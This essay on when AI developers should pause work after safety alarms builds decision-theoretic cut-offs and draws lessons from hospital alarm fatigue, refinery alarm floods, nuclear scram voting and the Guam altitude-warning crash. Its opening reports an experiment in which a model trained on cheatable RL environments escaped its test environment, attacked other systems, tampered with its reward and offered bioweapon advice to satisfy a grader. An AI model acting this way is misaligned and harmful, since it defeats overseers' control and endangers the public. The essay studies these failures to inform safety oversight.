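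OpenAI and Anthropic both found problems that their tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access to the model. After its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment.

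An Anthropic experiment suggests how much harm faulty training could do if nobody intervened. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its reward function. It was also willing, in order to satisfy a grader, to give advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly.

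The harm from a catastrophic cyberattack or a biological weapon matters most when comparing missed dangers with needless pauses, but nobody can estimate it from these incidents. Much of that harm would also fall on people outside the company developing the AI, while the company bears most of the cost of a pause.

### When should a developer pause?

Let *P* be the probability that the danger is real, given the alarm and everything else the developer knows. Let C_false be the cost of a needless pause, and let C_miss be the extra loss from continuing rather than pausing when the danger is real.

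If the developer pauses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *P*, so the expected cost of its mistake is (1 − *P*) × C_false. If it carries on, the expected cost is *P* × C_miss. Pausing is therefore better when

*P* × C_miss > (1 − *P*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*P* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless pause, the cut-off for pausing is a 1/21 probability of danger, or about 5 percent. A developer that always paused at exactly this probability would break even on average, although 20 of every 21 pauses would be needless.

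In the invented 200-question test, 37 percent of alarms are true when 1 model in 20 is dangerous. Assume that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 20. After an alarm, the expected harm is then 7.4 units (0.37 × 20) if the developer carries on and 0.63 units if it pauses. The developer should therefore pause, even though the alarm is probably false.

The next table compares policies for 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. It leaves out the cost of justified pauses.

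| Policy | Needless pauses | Missed dangers | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Always pause | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Pause at 8 answers or more | about 240 | 1 or 2 | about 270 |
| Pause at 10 answers or more | 76 | 5 | about 180 |
| Pause at 13 answers or more | about 8 | about 18 | about 360 |

When a missed danger is as bad as 20 needless pauses, the best limit is 10 answers. When the two errors were equally bad, the best limit was 13. Raising the limit from 10 to 13 here would prevent about 68 needless pauses but lead to roughly 13 more missed dangers.

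On these figures, the probability of danger before the test is 5 percent, already slightly above the cut-off. The developer should therefore wait for a passing score before going ahead, instead of going ahead until an alarm sounds. OpenAI has moved towards a similar default for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

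### How much depends on the cost estimates

The 20-to-1 ratio is only an example. The table below shows how the cut-off changes with the ratio, and how common dangerous models must be before an alarm from the 200-question test justifies a pause.

| Cost of a miss, in needless pauses | Probability above which to pause | Share of dangerous models above which one alarm justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|
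| 1 | 50% | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 17% | 1 in 57 |
| 20 | 4.8% | about 1 in 225 |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 11,000 |

People who disagree about the ratio can therefore accept the same test result and the same rule, yet reach opposite decisions. A very high ratio can also require a pause whatever the test result. If 1 model in 20 is dangerous, a model that passes the test still has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the cut-off for a ratio of 1,000. The developer would then need a more informative test, or safeguards that reduced the harm from a miss.

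The result also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a miss costs 20 units in total, but the developer bears only 4 of them and the whole cost of a pause. The developer's own cut-off for pausing is then a 20 percent chance that the alarm is true. It would ignore an alarm with a 10 percent chance of being true, although a pause would be better overall. This is a reason to settle the limit before the alarm sounds, or to let someone outside the developer set it.

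A less disruptive response is justified at a lower probability of danger, provided that it still prevents the harm. OpenAI's August rules for serious monitoring alerts apply this reasoning to single activities, such as a training run. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Stopping one run for a few hours disrupts little, so it is reasonable to require near certainty that the alert is false before letting the run continue.

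The September incident showed that such a rule can fail in practice. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

### What if rivals carry on?

The formula assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. It may not, because a competitor might build or release an equally dangerous model. If pausing prevents only a fraction *f* of the harm, the cut-off becomes

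C_false / (C_false + *f* × C_miss)

With a ratio of 20 to 1 and *f* equal to one quarter, the cut-off rises from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. If a pause prevents nothing, it is never justified, and it could make matters worse by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

OpenAI has said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

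The objection is much stronger against delaying a release than against stopping a training run that might itself do harm. If a release is delayed, criminals who want to misuse the model may switch to a rival's. But OpenAI's training pauses guarded mainly against attacks by its own agents during training. Those agents are just as dangerous if a rival carries on training, so *f* stays close to 1.

Coordination could raise *f* for the other dangers. Anthropic distinguishes a company's decision to put safety before speed from an arrangement that slows the whole field, and it supports a lawful and verifiable mechanism for slowing the field. But if one alarm stops work at every company, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, C_false also rises. With ten similar companies, a shared pause might cost about ten times as much as a pause at one, although none would fall behind the others.

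### Adding the cost of a weaker response

The formula also treats each alarm separately, but critics expect false alarms to cause alarm fatigue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about RL environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It did not say that earlier false alarms had led reviewers to dismiss these warnings, and the review system was already struggling to keep up with the number of new environments.

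A developer can include alarm fatigue in C_false. Suppose each needless pause lowers the chance of responding to one later danger by 5 percentage points. If a miss counts as 20 units, this adds an expected loss of one unit, which doubles C_false from one unit to two and raises the cut-off from about 5 to 9 percent. If each needless pause lowers the chance of responding to five later dangers by the same amount, the cut-off rises to 23 percent.

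That would be enough to rule out pausing for many weak alarms, but not for an alarm with a 37 percent chance of being true. To rule out that pause too, a single needless pause would have to lower the chance of responding to one later danger by about 54 percentage points, or by a similar total across several later dangers.

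## Do people stop responding to alarms that are usually false?

The harm from a needless pause depends partly on how much it weakens people's response to the next alarm. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often that researchers can watch the same nurse respond many times. In laboratories, people ignore alarms that are usually false. It is less clear that nurses do so in ways that harm patients, because they seem to be good at picking out the alarms that matter.

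### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

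The team checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. Four nurses with doctoral training compared each alarm with seven electrical recordings of the heartbeat and, when available, the patient's blood pressure and blood oxygen. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the blood pressure kept pulsing. When two reviewers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent. The review found that 88.8 percent of the alarms were false.

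| What the monitor reported | Alarms checked | Proportion false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of beating) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower run of such beats) | 4,361 | 95% |
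| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow run of such beats) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45 percent of the checked alarms, so the total is less representative than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the others were too.

Many of the unnecessary alarms came from poor settings. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, while the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced more than 15,000 alarms for the irregular rhythm and another 15,000 for the fast rate. It averaged 211 alarms of all types an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

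Other alarms came from pacemakers and some heart defects, which change the shape of the electrical signal in ways the software can mistake for a dangerous rhythm. The monitors had a mode for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

The software also failed to use all the evidence it had. In 91 percent of the false asystole alarms, reviewers could see a heartbeat in at least one of the seven recordings. The patient who produced 45 percent of the checked alarms had a weak signal in six recordings and an adequate one in the seventh. Only about 9 percent of the false alarms had poor signals, though Drew and colleagues had expected poor signals to cause many of them. Better software could therefore have prevented many false alarms without making the monitors less sensitive to real emergencies.

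### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be true and still need no response. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected every episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Hospital researchers call an alarm *actionable* if it needs a response. Nonactionable alarms include both false alarms and true alarms about harmless events, which roughly correspond to measurement error and proxy error. For example, a monitor may correctly detect a brief, harmless run of fast heartbeats, but such a run is a poor proxy for danger.

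Proxies can also become outdated. The most common alarms at UCSF, nearly 855,000 in the month, were for extra heartbeats. When hospitals began monitoring patients in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to deadly rhythms and treated them with drugs. In a trial published in 1989, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but 25 years later monitors were still reporting them. UCSF had made these alarms silent.

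The study counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded to them. It shows that nurses had good reason to distrust the monitors, but not that nurses missed emergencies as a result.

### The 2010 death and the official response

In 2010, a patient at an American medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who found this "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death". The alarms were true, but people had apparently stopped noticing them, which is the failure that critics of automatic pauses fear.

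The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013. It then required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014 and planned further requirements for 2016. Other deaths had added to the concern. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths. But an alarm-related death can have causes other than staff failing to respond, such as a faulty device or a badly chosen alarm limit.

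Nurses believe that false alarms do harm. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) surveyed one heart and transplant unit, where 38 of 39 nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off when they shouldn't. In a 2011 national survey of 4,278 people, 78 percent agreed. The heart and transplant unit had installed new monitors less than three months before its survey, and its nurses disliked them, which may have made their answers more negative.

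Questionnaires are still a common way to study the problem. For *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026) surveyed nurses in neonatal and children's intensive care at two Turkish hospitals about alarm fatigue and the care they had missed. A one-time survey can't show whether alarm fatigue causes missed care, since overwork could lead a nurse to report both.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

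Filming nurses gives better evidence of how they respond to alarms than asking them. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They recorded 5,070 alarms in 210 hours. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward were nonactionable.

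The team timed how long nurses took to reach or look in on a patient after a potentially critical type of alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. It compared those times with the number of nonactionable alarms that patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table shows the response times estimated by the team's statistical model.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
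|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In both places, the estimated response time at least doubled from the lowest group to the highest. On the ward, though, the observed median was slightly shorter in the highest group (8.3 minutes) than in the lowest (9.8 minutes). The increase there came from the slowest responses. In the highest group, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest.

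This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it has other possible explanations. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse may respond slowly because other patients need help, or because earlier visits showed that this child's alarms came from a loose sensor.

A larger study by Bonafide and other researchers at the same hospital could adjust for more of these factors, and it did not find the effect. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other factors mattered a lot:

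| Factor | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse with only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if not |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |

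The median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. But the average for actionable alarms was less than a minute, according to the hospital's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The nurses seem to have used the type of alarm and what they knew about the patient to judge which alarms were urgent. However, the study included only 50 actionable alarms, so it could easily have missed a rare but disastrous delay.

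The study also tested only two hours of exposure. Years of false alarms might slow nurses down even if two hours don't, and the faster responses of new nurses are consistent with that. Experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at recognising alarms that can wait.

Recent data from Sweden also suggest that staff keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the time for high-severity alarms, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second for low-severity ones. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling their load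 would delay the confirmation of a high-severity alarm by about a second. However, staff may confirm an alarm just to stop the noise, so these times don't measure how quickly patients were helped.

### Matching the response to the odds

Laboratory experiments can vary an alarm's reliability while keeping everything else the same. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called *probability matching*. The other 10 percent or so responded to all the alarms or none.

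Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true. A person who responds to a random 25 will catch about 6 of the true alarms and miss 19. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, the person should respond to all 100, since 25 percent is above the 5 percent cut-off. If needless responses are the worse error, the person should ignore every alarm. Responding to some at random is never better than both responding to all and ignoring all.

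Ignoring alarms could make a pause rule much less effective. In the invented 200-question test, 45 of the 50 dangerous models set off the alarm, and 37 percent of alarms are true. If managers acted on alarms at that same rate, with no other evidence to tell true alarms from false ones, they would halt work on only about 17 of those 45 models.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when they can and can't check them. In four experiments with 256 participants, the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When participants couldn't check and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left many alarms unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could compare an alarm with the underlying data. It stayed small even when checking took more effort, but giving participants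 another task changed their behaviour.

Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25 percent were. The level at which responses slow probably depends on the task, and students playing for a small bonus have much less at stake than a nurse or an AI developer. But these experiments show that a low share of true alarms can by itself make people ignore alarms, which has been hard to establish in hospital studies.

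### Air traffic control and weather warnings

When a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it alerts an air traffic controller, who can check the alert by looking at both aircraft on a screen. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts from actual air traffic control, and 45 percent were false. The proportion ranged from 28 to 58 percent.

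Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they weren't depending on it to notice the danger. Nearly half of the alerts were false, a much lower share than for the heart monitors at UCSF, and the controllers might have behaved differently if 9 alerts in 10 had been false.

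Weather warnings are rarer, and people have less opportunity to check them. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which LeClerc and Joslyn varied how many false alarms participants had experienced. False alarms made participants less willing to follow the advice. Outside the laboratory, people deciding whether to evacuate also weigh the cost of travel, the danger on the roads and the risk of looting, so distrust may explain only a small part of why they stay at home.

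Research on real tornado warnings is more reassuring. Researchers surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' records of false warnings. People in counties with a worse record were no less likely to report taking protective action. However, they may not have known the record, and survey answers can differ from what people do when a siren sounds.

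The number of false alarms and how officials explain them may also matter. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, reports that after a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. But it also reports that warnings for hazards with a high proportion of false alarms become less effective over time.

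### What hospitals have tried

#### Short delays

Many alarms sound for problems that end within seconds, so a monitor that waits briefly before sounding will disturb staff less. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit where 67 percent of the lower-priority blood-oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could eliminate 70 percent of alarms, but the estimate came from old recordings, with no data on how the delay would affect patients.

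The UCSF data show how delaying alarms could become dangerous. If the monitors had waited 10 seconds before reporting ventricular tachycardia, the number of true alarms would have fallen from 168 to 25. A 30-second delay would have left 12, all of them for cardiac arrests. The extra 20 seconds would have avoided only 13 more true alarms in a month, while delaying help in 12 emergencies. Drew and colleagues rejected the 30-second delay as too extreme. They were also completing a randomised trial to test whether a 20-second delay combined with a slightly lower limit was safe for blood-oxygen alarms.

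#### Limits fitted to the patient

Shanmugham and colleagues used a simulated ward to test alarm settings adjusted to the patient. Fifteen nurses and nursing assistants worked with the default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and another 15 worked with the adjusted settings, which produced 11. Participants addressed 68.9 percent of the alarms under the default settings and 86.7 percent under the adjusted ones. The group with the adjusted settings also made fewer errors and reported a lower workload.

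The adjusted group's higher percentage doesn't prove that it responded better to actionable alarms. All seven alarms that the adjustment removed were nonactionable, so both groups received the same eight actionable ones. The default group addressed about 12 alarms on average and the adjusted group between 9 and 10. Both groups may have addressed all eight actionable alarms and differed only in how many of the others they ignored.

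Adjusting real monitors can also be difficult. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive-care nurses to perform 40 tasks on a monitor they used at work. Half failed to change one of the lower blood-pressure limits. Only 16 managed to turn off the irregular-heartbeat alarms, the kind that had sounded thousands of times for one patient at UCSF.

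#### Training and new defaults

Hospitals can also change the default alarm settings and train their staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports on a pilot project that did both. Of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the project, almost all still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced trust. A manual for intensive-care nurses did somewhat better. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms nurses responded to effectively rose from 38.9 percent before they received the manual to 46.9 percent afterward, though they still silenced, ignored or responded late to more than half.

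UCSF replaced the audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm with a silent message, which it expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. About 5 percent of those alarms were true, but guidelines recommend no treatment for the rhythm, and none of the alarms in the study had accompanied an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Another hospital project gave the same alarm the highest priority so that nurses would look at every one.

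### How far the comparison extends to AI

An AI developer with a pause rule would face far fewer alarms than a nurse. Five indicators checked monthly, each with an 8 percent false-alarm rate, would produce about five false alarms a year for a harmless model. A bed at UCSF produced that many audible alarms in about 40 minutes. Five alarms a year are too few to become background noise, so the developer is unlikely to miss one the way staff apparently did in 2010.

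A developer could still learn to distrust its alarms. The laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to how reliable they think an alarm is, and a few expensive, needless pauses might change a manager's opinion. None of these studies measured how much one false alarm weakens the response to the next when alarms are months apart, and estimating the harm from a needless pause requires that figure. Tornado warnings may be a closer comparison than heart monitors, because they are infrequent and acting on them is disruptive.

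With so few alarms, a developer can spend days investigating each one. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that investigating alarms would do much to keep people from ignoring them. But a developer can't check whether a model is dangerous as directly as a nurse can check a patient or a controller can check a screen.

Experience with false alarms is also a better guide on a hospital ward than in AI development. A nurse who learns that a certain alarm never needs treatment will probably still be right next year, but AI models keep becoming more capable, so an alarm that has always been false could later be real.

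The people in these studies could choose whether to respond, which is the biggest difference from a hard trigger. In the invented test, a hard trigger would halt work on all 45 dangerous models that set off the alarm, not just 17. If people tend to ignore unreliable alarms, that is partly an argument for making the response automatic.

But people still control the rule. After several needless pauses, they could raise the limit, drop the test or end the next pause too soon, much as nurses turn off alarms they distrust and plant operators disable shutdown systems. Studies of response times don't measure how likely this is. Relaxing a rule isn't always a mistake. UCSF relaxed its rule after checking thousands of alarms and finding that one kind was nearly always false and never needed treatment.

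The hospital evidence applies more directly to the alerts that AI companies receive while their systems are running. Like nurses, the staff who review these alerts may have to judge many of them while doing other work. The Philadelphia results suggest workload may matter more than the number of recent false alarms, since nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two.

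## What happened in industry when alarms and automatic shutdowns fired too often?

Critics expect AI companies to loosen a rule after too many needless alarms, and official investigations in several industries give some evidence on whether people do this. At a British refinery, alarms overwhelmed the operators. Nuclear plants kept their automatic shutdowns and made them rarer. American aviation officials muted an altitude warning on Guam. China dropped an automatic stock-market halt within days, while the United States has kept a similar rule and revised it several times.

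### The Milford Haven refinery

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire. Operators shut down the other affected units but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In that unit, a valve below a distillation column had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column but couldn't leave. It escaped through the pressure-relief system, overfilled a drum on the way to the flare and broke a corroded pipe. Roughly five hours after the trouble began, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

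In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two seconds. The system gave high priority to 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms, although many only provided information. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that the excess of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blames displays that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed.

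Most of these alarms were probably true, because the plant was in trouble. But each one indicated a symptom, and the operators needed to find the cause. More accurate sensors would have helped with the stuck valve but would not have much reduced the number of alarms.

The case also gives little support to the argument against hard triggers. The operators could choose whether to stop the cracking unit, and HSE lists attempts to keep it running "when it should have been shut down" among the failures. Its investigators recommended fewer alarms and a clear distinction between safety-critical alarms and the rest. They also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm, which supports automatic protection.

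#### Targets for alarm rates

Five years after the explosion, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. A paper from ABB, which sells control systems, lists some of the guide's targets, and a paper from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the usual definition of an alarm flood.

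| Measure | Target or definition |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady running | Under 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| End of an alarm flood | Under 5 alarms in 10 minutes |
| High-priority alarms | 5% of the total |
| Medium-priority alarms | 15% of the total |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 26 times the level that defines an alarm flood, and the proportion of high-priority alarms was 17 times the target set later.

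The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they don't come mainly from experiments. The magazine gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over a long period. EEMUA has continued to revise its guide, and the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), covers the design, management and procurement of alarm systems.

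An engineer could meet a target for the number of alarms by deleting one that is usually false but occasionally vital. The IChemE paper defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, which is a better test of which alarms to keep. By that definition, an engineer could turn any alarm that requires no action into a silent message, as UCSF did with one of its heart-rhythm alarms.

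### Automatic reactor shutdowns

The closest industrial equivalent to an automatic pause is the *scram*, or reactor trip, at a nuclear reactor. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and the level of the chain reaction. If any of these crosses its limit, the protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds, without needing an operator's agreement.

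A single faulty sensor could shut down a reactor that is working normally, so designers install several sensors for the same quantity and combine their results. In a common arrangement, four separate channels each compare a sensor's reading with the limit, and the reactor shuts down automatically if at least two of the readings are past it.

Let *a* be the probability that a harmless channel wrongly votes to trip, and *b* the probability that a channel fails to vote when the danger is real. If the channels' errors are independent, the two-out-of-four rule gives

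false trip = 6*a*²(1 − *a*)² + 4*a*³(1 − *a*) + *a*⁴

missed danger = 4*b*³(1 − *b*) + *b*⁴

The system trips falsely only if at least two channels vote wrongly, and it misses a real danger only if at least three channels fail. The table compares several voting rules, using an invented figure of 1 percent for both *a* and *b*.

| Votes needed to trip | False trip | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
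| 1 of 4 | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.000001% | 3.9% |

Compared with a single sensor, requiring one vote out of four almost eliminates misses but quadruples false trips, and requiring all four does the reverse. Requiring two out of four cuts false trips by a factor of about 17 and misses by a factor of about 2,500.

The fourth channel also lets technicians take one channel out of the vote for testing during maintenance, which leaves a two-out-of-three rule. If they had to set that channel to "trip" instead, one wrong vote from the other three would stop the reactor. With the figures above, that would raise the chance of a false trip from 0.03 percent to 3 percent.

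#### When the channels fail together

Voting is much less effective when one fault affects every channel. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a shared cause, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on all four sensors, the probability of a missed danger rises from 0.0004 percent to about 0.1 percent. Nearly all of those misses come from the shared cause, so adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would barely reduce the probability. Voting among AI tests is limited in the same way when the tests share questions or graders.

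In February 1983, an automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The protection system detected a low water level in a steam generator and sent a valid shutdown signal, but the two circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed because the same part stuck in both. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

The breakers had also failed three days earlier, when an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Because the manual trip hid the failure, staff found it only when they reviewed the records after the second event, whereas they would have noticed a needless shutdown at once.

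The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to have a procedure for reviewing every unplanned trip before restarting. It also required better testing of the breakers and, in many plants, a second mechanism for opening them automatically. None of these changes loosened the trip limits.

#### Counting the shutdowns

The NRC has published a scram rate for each American reactor since 2000. The rate is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of running with a sustained chain reaction, calculated over the past four quarters. Seven thousand hours is roughly a year of operation at 80 percent availability. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75.

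The NRC carries out extra inspections when a plant's shutdown rate exceeds 3, with higher thresholds at 6 and 25. It therefore treats frequent shutdowns as a possible sign of problems with the plant or how its owner runs it. A plant can't lower the rate by switching off the protection system, because its licence requires it to keep the system in service.

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several unplanned scrams, or emergency shutdowns, a year. By the 2000s, the average was below one. Owners had a strong financial reason to prevent scrams. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor stays shut for two days and electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner loses about $1.9 million in sales.

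Much of the improvement came from changes outside the voting system. Many scrams had followed real disturbances that the sensors read correctly, such as a failed pump or a badly controlled flow of water to the steam generators. Owners didn't want these scrams, but they weren't false alarms. Owners investigated the causes, replaced unreliable equipment, improved the controls and changed how they tested the protection channels.

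The rule on automatic trips stayed in force because the NRC was willing to correct its details, and it allowed some trips to become less strict. At some plants, for example, an interlock lets the reactor keep running after its turbine stops if the reactor is at or below about half power. Owners had to show by analysis that the reactor would stay safe, and changes to the limits in a plant's licence needed the NRC's approval.

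Counting shutdowns can create a bad incentive. The NRC's rate includes scrams that operators start by hand, and industry representatives warned that an operator might hesitate to start one if each counted against the plant. An AI company that rewarded managers for having few pauses would have the same problem.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too soon on its approach to Guam and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that 228 of the 254 people aboard died. It lists the probable cause as the captain's poor preparation and execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It says the FAA contributed to the accident by deliberately restricting a system that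 warns controllers when an aircraft is too low.

The system, called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, compares an aircraft's altitude and predicted path with a safe minimum. If the aircraft is too low, the controller sees and hears an alert and can warn the pilots. The system is an alarm rather than a hard trigger because it does not take control of the aircraft.

The minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system at Guam had produced many nuisance alerts. Staff changed its settings so that it covered only a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, according to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). The ring was less than 4 percent of the area inside the 55-mile circle and excluded all the airspace near the runway, where a descending aircraft was most likely to need the warning.

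Local staff, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed to use the ring only until they found a better solution, but NTSB investigators found no written record of the agreement. Engineers prepared the settings in March 1993, and the change took effect in February 1995. In an evaluation that July, the FAA noted that the system was operating but inhibited. A new version of the software in 1996 kept the same ring, which was still in place at the time of the crash, two and a half years after the temporary change began.

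Simulations later indicated that the unrestricted system would have alerted the controller about 64 seconds before impact. That might well have been enough time to warn the crew, if the controller had noticed the alert and passed it on.

Flight 801 did set off other warnings. A working altitude alert appeared on a separate radar display about six seconds before impact, but the controller responsible was not watching the flight. In the cockpit, an automatic voice called out "minimums" 12 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had begun to climb then, but he did not start to abandon the landing until about four seconds before impact. Restoring the muted system would therefore have made the crash less likely, but might not have prevented it.

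#### Two earlier reviews

The FAA had already been warned about excluding areas from altitude alerts. In 1989, a USAir jet struck power cables while approaching Kansas City. The altitude alert did not sound because the aircraft was inside an area that staff had excluded to reduce false alarms. According to the NTSB accident report on flight 801, the board then asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA added guidance to its manual, and the board accepted this response in January 1994, 13 months before Guam's much larger exclusion took effect.

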